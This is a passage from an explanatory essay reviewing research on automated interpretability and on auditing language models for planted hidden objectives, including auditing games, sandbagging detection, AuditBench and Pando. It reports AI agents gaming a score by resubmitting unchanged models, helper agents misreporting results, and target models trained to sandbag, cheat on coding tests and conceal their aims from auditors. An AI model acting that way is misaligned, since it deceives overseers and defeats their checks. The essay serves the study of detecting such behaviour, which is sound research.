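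But so many labels are hard for people to use. Choi and colleagues found that even good labels needed further sorting first, so they had a language model group the neurons by topic, but the groups were sometimes uninformative. A developer would therefore depend on a model to choose which machine-written labels she reads. An AI system inspecting a target model for its own purposes could work through far more labels than she could, or ignore them and use the recorded activations.

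Judging by Huang and colleagues' swaps, activations seem to be the better way to locate components, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system also uses them. Given groups of prompts, it runs statistical tests to find the components that are much more active on one group than on the others. They tried it on a small transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, which makes its circuits easier to follow. Earlier researchers had spent about a day on this model and identified four neurons that help it close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The automatic search found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one because that neuron activates on both kinds of quotation mark, and the other because its role shows up in a quantity the search didn't measure.

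The search was much faster, but it only found neurons that distinguish one group of prompts from another, whereas the earlier researchers had worked out how the neurons operate together as a circuit. It also started from 16 groups of Python prompts that people had chosen, including one for each kind of quotation mark. An inspector looking for an unknown goal would first have to guess which situations to compare.

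## Agents that run interpretability experiments by themselves

An AI agent can form a hypothesis, test it and revise it without waiting for a person. If AI inspectors are faster than human researchers at more than bulk work such as labelling, the difference should be visible in these experiments.

Testing whether agents are faster requires a human time to compare with, and good records are scarce. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with six published circuit analyses, each by three to five authors. They describe such work as taking several researchers a substantial amount of time. People spent about a day searching for four quotation-mark neurons in a much simpler model. The circuits in the six analyses have between 8 and 64 components and come from ordinary language models, so each probably took people days or more.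 That estimate is too vague to show how many times faster an agent is.

### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from the company Anthropic. They gave it a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the components that earlier researchers had found to make up the circuit. The agent therefore didn't have to find the circuit. Its job was to work out what each component does, using four tools:

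- The logit lens converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to answer from that output alone.
- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens an attention head draws on.
- Activation patching tests whether a component affects the model's answer.
- A lookup tool lists the position of each token, so that the agent can aim its experiments at the right one.

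For an intermediate state $h$, the logit lens computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h))$$

where LN rescales the numbers, $W_U$ turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it reads the latest results, writes down several hypotheses and requests the next experiments, giving a reason for each. It can write its own prompts, and it is instructed to run patching experiments before reaching a conclusion. Once it has described every component, Claude groups them by function without running more experiments.

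One of the six tasks is the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 of layer 9, known in the published analysis as a "name mover" head, helps to copy the right name to the end. The agent noticed that the head attended mostly to whichever person was not giving the present. It considered three explanations: the head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to anyone who isn't acting, or simply to a name near the start. To test them, it tried sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of whoever isn't acting, but only for people and not for companies. This agrees with the published account and adds a condition to it. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

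Across all six tasks, with three runs of each, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Another language model, GPT-5, then tried to match each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. The agent's descriptions were fairly close to the human experts' but usually fell short of full agreement.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a much simpler "one-shot" system. They ran all the experimental tools on ten prompts, picked the patching prompts at random, and had Claude write a description from the results in a single pass. The one-shot system did about as well as the agent. An agent can only save time between experiments, but letting this one choose the follow-ups brought no consistent gain. A human researcher could run the same fixed set of experiments with a script and have a language model read the output.

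However, the scoring may have hidden a benefit, because the agent gets no credit for discovering that a head ignores companies if the published description doesn't mention companies. Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to test and refine its hypotheses as a key advantage over the one-shot system, but comparing final answers cannot measure that ability.

### Why agreement with published answers is weak evidence

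Claude may have already known some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it named the heads by layer and number. It listed four of the published groups exactly and added two incorrect heads to a fifth. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave imperfect answers even though it had memorised the published ones. On another task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the published findings but could still guess an algorithm much like the published one. Researchers have studied only a few circuits in this much detail, and each has few plausible explanations, so a well-read model has a good chance of guessing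 correctly.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{scrambled result}$$

Accuracy on the Mary-and-John task hardly changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems. Memory alone therefore can't explain their performance. But the test doesn't show that Claude could have worked out the circuit without having read about it, because a system that already knew what to look for could recognise the circuit in noisy data and would also fail once the data became pure noise.

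The published answers also have problems. The analysis of the Mary-and-John task in another model, Pythia-160M, lists head 6 of layer 2 as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. General text isn't an entirely fair test, because the label was meant to describe the head's role in one task, but the agent had found the same inconsistency on its own prompts. In the box-tracking circuit, the published analysis describes 40 heads as fetching the right object, but checks on 500 examples showed that some of them don't clearly do so. An agent that describes such a head correctly loses marks because its answer differs from the published one.

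### Swapping components instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes to the residual stream (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and defined the distance between two heads as

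$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes.

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head scores

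$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average over all heads lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. Haklay and colleagues applied the test to five of the six tasks:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-shot (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
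| Recalling an object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On every task, both systems beat random grouping and the published groups beat the agent's average, though only slightly on the colour task. The agent did better than the one-shot system on two tasks and worse on three. Its worst result was on the box-tracking circuit, which has 64 heads and is by far the largest. The first row also provides evidence about memorisation, because Claude could recite most of the published groups for that circuit, yet the groups it produced from its own analyses scored far lower.

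Since the swap test relies only on the model's behaviour, researchers can use it on a network that nobody has studied. It also let them pick out the better runs, which matters because results varied a lot between runs. But it checks only the grouping, so an agent could correctly group three heads and still misdescribe what they do. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Research with an automatic score

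Speed should help an agent most when it can find out immediately whether an idea worked. Agents had this advantage in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models. One was deception, defined in the study as stating something the model privately knows to be false when someone pressures it. The agents were changing models rather than explaining them, but they sometimes used the models' internals. For instance, many of their methods for reducing flattery of users shifted a model's activations away from a "sycophantic" direction while it generated training examples.

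Five agents worked in parallel and could read one another's results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor, after which a separate program scored the trained model on several benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

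On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six proposals from human researchers averaged 20 per cent. These averages aren't comparable, because the agents' figure counts only the best method from each run of roughly 150 attempts, while the human figure counts all six proposals. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The 28 researchers who took part across seven kinds of misbehaviour had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't see it run or revise it, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

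The agents' speed was less dramatic than their scores. They took 9.7 hours to overtake the best human idea on deception, and 6.4 hours on average across the seven kinds of misbehaviour. A team of five agents needed about a working day to beat an idea that a person had written, without testing it, in a working day or less. The agents could try something, see the score and try again for up to two days. Researchers with the same opportunity would probably have improved their ideas too.

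Fast iteration also has a drawback, because the agents get better at whatever the score measures. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent, meaning that the training made the model worse on the second. The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

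### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers no program could score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

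The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents fell short even though they had time left. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5 hours. The table agent tried six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours, when it still had 110 hours left. Both agents tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved on to less interesting ideas. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers kept telling them that the drafts weren't good enough, and they responded mainly by adding caveats.

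The table agent's main error was to conclude that the model's internals contained no useful warning signs after it tried six hand-designed statistics and found none useful. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own AI reviewer had objected that six statistics could not establish such a claim. An inspector could easily make the same error and declare a model free of hidden objectives after a handful of failed searches.

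Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the table experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The agents did show some good scientific habits. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the lead agents caught all five cases in which their helper agents had misreported a result.

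### Which kind of task goal inference is

Agents can score some parts of goal inference automatically. An agent that suspects the CoinRun player is heading for the wall can predict its moves in a thousand new levels and count how often it is right. But "go right" would score just as well until someone thought of testing a wall that the player could walk through. The agent can use the score to compare the hypotheses it already has, but not to find missing ones or to decide when it has ruled out enough. Even a perfect score on behaviour would leave the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Chen and colleagues contrast their benchmarks with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Finding an aim that a model conceals is a similar task.

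Model organisms supply the missing score, so researchers can use them to test investigator agents, which are language models that choose and run their own tests on a target. But the problems with published circuits could recur. An agent that has read about the model with chocolate in its recipes might name the planted aim after seeing one strange recipe, without having learned anything from its experiments. If developers tune an agent on a few model organisms, it might also get good at finding those particular flaws, much as the prompt-injection team got good at one benchmark.

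Nobody can check an agent's conclusion about a released model against a known answer, so a developer has to judge the investigation. If the agent reports that it found no hidden objective, the developer needs to know which goals it considered, which inputs it tried and why it stopped. An AI system that inspects a model before trusting it with a task needs the same information, but it might have no one to tell it that it stopped too soon.

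## Audits of models with a planted objective, by people and by agents

Researchers often use model organisms in an auditing game. A red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a blue team that knows nothing about the training tries to find it. Human teams and AI agents have both played this game on the model that puts chocolate in recipes, so their results can be compared directly.

### How the model got its aim

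Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains how the red team made this model. The team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, including the fondness for chocolate. It then trained a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on machine-written documents that presented these errors as real. Finally, it trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52.

The red team left the other five behaviours out of training as a test. Nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's belief that reward models score them highly. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which was good evidence that it had learned the aim and not just 47 separate habits.

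At first the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. The red team trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. When asked about chocolate in a sushi recipe, the finished model gives a vague answer about depth of flavour.

### What the human teams did

Four teams of researchers investigated the model. Three also had a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the red team told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of the model's other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

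The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its many quirks. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answers, a technique called prefilling. When the opening suggested that the model was making private notes about what not to mention, it sometimes went on to write that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

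Three teams succeeded, and the one without access to the training data failed. The successful teams first found the small part of the data that described errors in reward models. They could then read the list of errors there or ask the model for everything it knew about them. On the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents after 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which SAE features became active, and searched the training texts that activated those features most.

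Anthropic later found a simpler explanation for what had looked like reading a secret out of the model's activations. Semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the same documents just as well when given the same prompt. Both the prompt and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so a search engine could match them without examining the model.

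Activations were more useful when the search started from a behaviour. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe only finds more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model writes that recipe relate to errors in reward models, and switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is direct evidence linking the habit to its root cause, which labels alone can't provide.

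Anthropic also tested other techniques after the game. In one, the model wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns. It had learned to hide its objective only when speaking as the assistant, and as the user it eventually asked directly about the reason for its behaviour.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The game also gave the winners an unrealistic advantage, because a developer can't expect to find a handful of documents that fully explain what is wrong with a model.

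### An agent on the same model

People who have learned a model's planted objective can't audit that model again, and it's hard to recruit enough experts to compare methods properly. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an agent that can repeat an audit as many times as researchers like, starting from the same point each time. The agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic found that semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to finding the objective.

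A single agent won 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents settled on an approach too soon. It could also lose track of its earlier findings during a long investigation, which people do less often.

Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) copies this arrangement. Ten agents audit the same model separately. Another agent, the super-auditor, receives their conclusions, and it can read the complete record of any audit and run more tests before giving the final verdict.

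Pooling should help with fixation, because agents that start separately can fixate on different hypotheses. How much it helps depends on what happens to a correct answer once one agent has found it. If each agent succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $n$ agents succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.13$ and ten agents, the chance that at least one agent is right is about 75 per cent. If Anthropic's pools were of that size, the right answer was often in the pool when the final answer was wrong. At least one of four agents would be right about 43 per cent of the time, so the pool did roughly as well as four agents with a judge who always recognised the right answer. The shortfall is more surprising because a super-auditor can also piece together an answer from partial findings.

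The ability to make copies is an advantage here, since it roughly tripled the success rate. But more copies produce more candidate answers, and something still has to choose among them. That choice is like the serial part of a job in Amdahl's law, which extra processors can't speed up.

People did better than the agents at this game. All three human teams with training data won. If each team had had a single agent's 13 per cent chance of winning, all three would have won about 0.2 per cent of the time. With the 42 per cent chance of a pooled agent, they would all have won about 7 per cent of the time. People were therefore almost certainly better than a single agent, but three teams are too few to be sure they were better than a pooled one. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have raised the agent's score.

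The comparison covers only accuracy, since these results don't include the agents' running times. It is also more than a year old, and newer agents may do better. Researchers have since audited the same kind of model with natural language autoencoders.

### Telling flawed models from sound ones

Everyone who took part in Anthropic's auditing game knew that something was wrong with the model. A developer preparing a release doesn't know whether her model is flawed, and if she wrongly concludes that it is, she may delay the release or retrain the model unnecessarily.

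In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a human team could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, for example to seem too weak to be dangerous. A blue team of three or four people received five models and their test scores. Two of the models did worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The red team could make its models mislead the blue team.

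The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent for each of the harmless models, and wrote "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The probes had indicated deception in a sandbagging model, but they had also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

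In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer to a test question was a good way to recover a hidden ability. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. But the training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each.

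The team made these two mistakes partly because it lacked time. It did not train one of the harmless models or try the single-example method on the hacking test where the other sandbagger, Oak, was holding back. Taylor and colleagues think those experiments would probably have corrected both mistakes, although some false alarms would have been hard to avoid. A faster inspector would have had a clear advantage, because the team already knew which experiments to run. But the game had only human auditors, so its results don't show how an agent would have done.

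Egler and colleagues tested agents on a different problem that also involves false alarms. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and the agent had to judge whether a customer had made a model harmful. It could compare the fine-tuned model with the original and inspect the customer's training data, and it gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

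When the agent had every tool and the threshold allowed no false alarms, it caught the harmful models in 6.2 per cent of audits. Allowing one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models raised this to 56.2 per cent. With a smaller set of tools, the agent caught 45.3 per cent without any false alarms. An agent's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, and giving an agent more tools can make it worse at telling harmful models from harmless ones.

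A person and an agent working together did well on an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that they identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so this is weak evidence about models that do hide it.

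### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

An inspector might find one planted flaw because of a quirk in how researchers planted it. For a broader test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 target models made from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

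One way of implanting a behaviour was to train the model on conversations in which an assistant displayed it. The other was to train it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Two further training methods discouraged the model from confessing. The milder one used examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

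The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The investigator could always chat with the target. The other black-box tools included prefilling, having the target write a user's message, and having it continue text outside any conversation. Each of these had a plain version, in which the investigator wrote every prompt, and a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the target's responses. Another tool gave results from Petri, a separate agent that holds test conversations with the target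 following preset instructions. The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which push the target's activations in a chosen direction while it answers.

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
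| Chat and the plain version of any of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Their advantage came from the scaffolding, since the versions without it did no better than chat. An AI system should be better than a person at generating a hundred varied prompts at a time, though a human researcher could use the same tool.

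Much of the gain also came from the models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on those models after the milder training against confession and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. Since the four groups of models are the same size, its average success rate on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31 per cent. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text. If so, the investigator was partly recovering the training data, which is also how the human teams won the game.

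White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest targets, the models trained on documents with the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles and one kind of steering, each of which beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

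How often the investigator found a behaviour could depend heavily on the tool. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAEs it found it in 8, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this behaviour, but when the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in almost every run.

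The investigator did worst on the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, succeeding in 22.2 per cent of runs across all the tools. On these models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 points better. A developer can't know which group of test models her own model most resembles.

Even a success in this test might not help her much, because she would receive ten guesses, nine of which could be wrong, and have no answer key to check them against. The success rates are also not comparable with the 13 and 42 per cent from Anthropic's game, where the agent had to find one root cause but could search the training data.

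### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation, by giving a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt and asking for ten guesses. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help when the same model worked as an agent with them. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Sometimes the agent barely used the tool, most clearly with text completion. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version, the agent never called it. On the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time. The plain version could produce the evidence, but the agent had to think of using it repeatedly and with varied prompts.

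A tool can also distract an agent from questions it would otherwise have asked. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as those with only chat. Half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which investigators with only chat hardly ever considered. With Petri, successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs for one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for another, a concern for animal welfare that leads the model to withhold information.

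In other cases the agent saw good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases without solving the problem. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour. This clue would have been obvious to someone who already knew about the cheating, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for it.

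These failures limit what complete coverage of a model can achieve. An inspector with a label for every active component would have even more clues of the programming-format kind, but also more irrelevant ones. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the SAE and activation-oracle outputs in several stages before an agent could use them. An AI system inspecting a target for its own purposes would face the same difficulty, because it too would have to work out what the evidence means. The gap may narrow as agents improve. Researchers have also tried a different approach on AuditBench, using introspection adapters to make the target describe its own behaviour. AuditBench's investigations used only agents, so they don't show whether people would make better use of the same tools.

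### Planted flaws and natural ones

Most of AuditBench's targets have behaviours that an investigator could describe without mentioning an aim. For example, an investigator succeeds by reporting that a model becomes more and more peppy, without explaining why. A few targets are closer to having goals, such as the model that steers conversations towards its hidden aim of making users attached to it. But even then the investigator doesn't have to predict what else the model would do to pursue that goal, whereas the teams in Anthropic's game made such predictions when they listed the 52 behaviours. The success rates therefore mostly measure how well agents find hidden rules.

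Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training might be spread more widely. But a red team can train a model directly to sandbag, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that this may make the sandbagging harder to detect than if the model had learned it by accident. They add that models with a password may be unusually easy to restore to full performance, so their success in doing this with a single training example may not carry over to a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

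AuditBench also contained an accidental flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviour they hadn't intended, and it found one consistent problem. After answering, some targets went on to write the user's reply as well. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost always with models that had received the stronger training against confession. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in that training had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

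A machine inspector found this natural flaw because of its speed, since few people would read 11,060 transcripts. The flaw was also plainly visible in the targets' answers, and checking the training data was enough to explain it. The same scan could miss a hidden aim that seldom affected what a model wrote.

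## Whether measurements of a model's internals add to questioning it

A goal that seldom affects what a model writes may still leave traces in its weights and activations. An inspector can look for these traces with tools that summarise those values, but such a tool is worth using only if it provides information she couldn't have got by questioning the model.

White-box tools did little to help investigators in AuditBench, but the right prompts exposed many of the target models, which left not much for the tools to add. Even when a tool seems to help, it may only have led the investigator to a better question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they built a set of test models to avoid it.

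### Models with a known rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input describes a case using ten named fields, and each copy learned its own decision tree, which depends on one to four of them. For example, a copy might learn to violate the policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

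A third of the copies also learned to give their true rule as the reason for a decision. Another third learned to give a false reason, which mentions only fields that the true rule does not use. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

This design controls how much an inspector can learn by asking. Let $D$ be the decisions she has seen, $V$ any explanation she has obtained, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new input $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by no more than

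$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. If the explanation gives away the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no white-box tool can help.

In the experiment, an agent saw ten decisions by one copy and had to predict 90 others. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from the ten decisions, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the new cases. Some agents also received the copy's explanations or the output of one white-box tool for the same ten cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two points.

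| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the copies worked best when their explanations were true. When they gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching worked best, followed by gradients. Both tools measure how strongly the decision depends on each field. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" would change if the numbers representing a field changed slightly. Relevance patching is a related way of tracing the decision back to the input.

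The other tools gave no reliable benefit. AuditBench's investigators also had SAEs and the logit lens but no gradient scores, so the two sets of results are consistent.

These tools probably failed because a model represents a car's colour whether or not colour affects its decision. In the car-buying copies, whether the rule used a field explained 56 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. It explained only 2 per cent of the variation in logit-lens scores, while the field's identity explained 47 per cent.

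Gains of three to five points are small, but the best tool found more than those gains reflect. Among copies with no explanation, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The agent still often got the thresholds wrong, which made its predictions less accurate. When the rule had four fields, every method was right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right up to 60 per cent of the time.

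Some of the gain may also come from the fact that the agents couldn't choose their own questions. An inspector who suspected that logging mattered could switch it on, leave the other nine fields unchanged, and see whether the decision changed. A gradient gives her similar information without the extra question. Relevance patching had an advantage of about 10 points when agents saw only three decisions, and less as they saw more. Zhong and colleagues haven't yet tested agents that choose their own questions.

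Knowing what kind of rule to look for was almost as useful as seeing inside the model. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, and used only the ten decisions, was right 77.1 per cent of the time on copies with no explanation and 78.5 per cent on copies with false explanations. Someone inspecting an ordinary model can't safely assume what kind of rule it follows.

Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent try to improve on these methods. It ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, but its best result beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error. The agent tried SAE features, attention weights and hidden states, and found no new source of useful information. Its speed let it search the available methods thoroughly, and the methods themselves seem to have been the limit.

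Gradients could show a developer that a model's decision to violate a policy depends on whether anyone is logging its actions. She would want to know that, but would still have to find out why. Gradient scores also apply only to what is in the input. A request for a recipe doesn't mention reward models, for example, so scoring its words wouldn't have revealed why the model in Anthropic's auditing game added chocolate.

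### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Another approach is to subtract. If an inspector has the model from before fine-tuning, she can run both versions on the same text and look at how their activations differ. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average difference

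$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a passage, $N$ is the number of passages, and $h$ is the activation in the middle layer. They then inserted this difference into a short prompt to see which words the model would predict, and steered the model by adding the difference to its activations as it wrote.

One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

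In a test on 33 model organisms, an agent running GPT-5 received the method's results and could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms, while a black-box agent with 50 prompts did so for 39 per cent. The two agents earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5, which required specific details, for 30 and 1 per cent of the organisms respectively. Without sending any prompts of its own, the agent with the activation differences still identified the general subject for 82 per cent.

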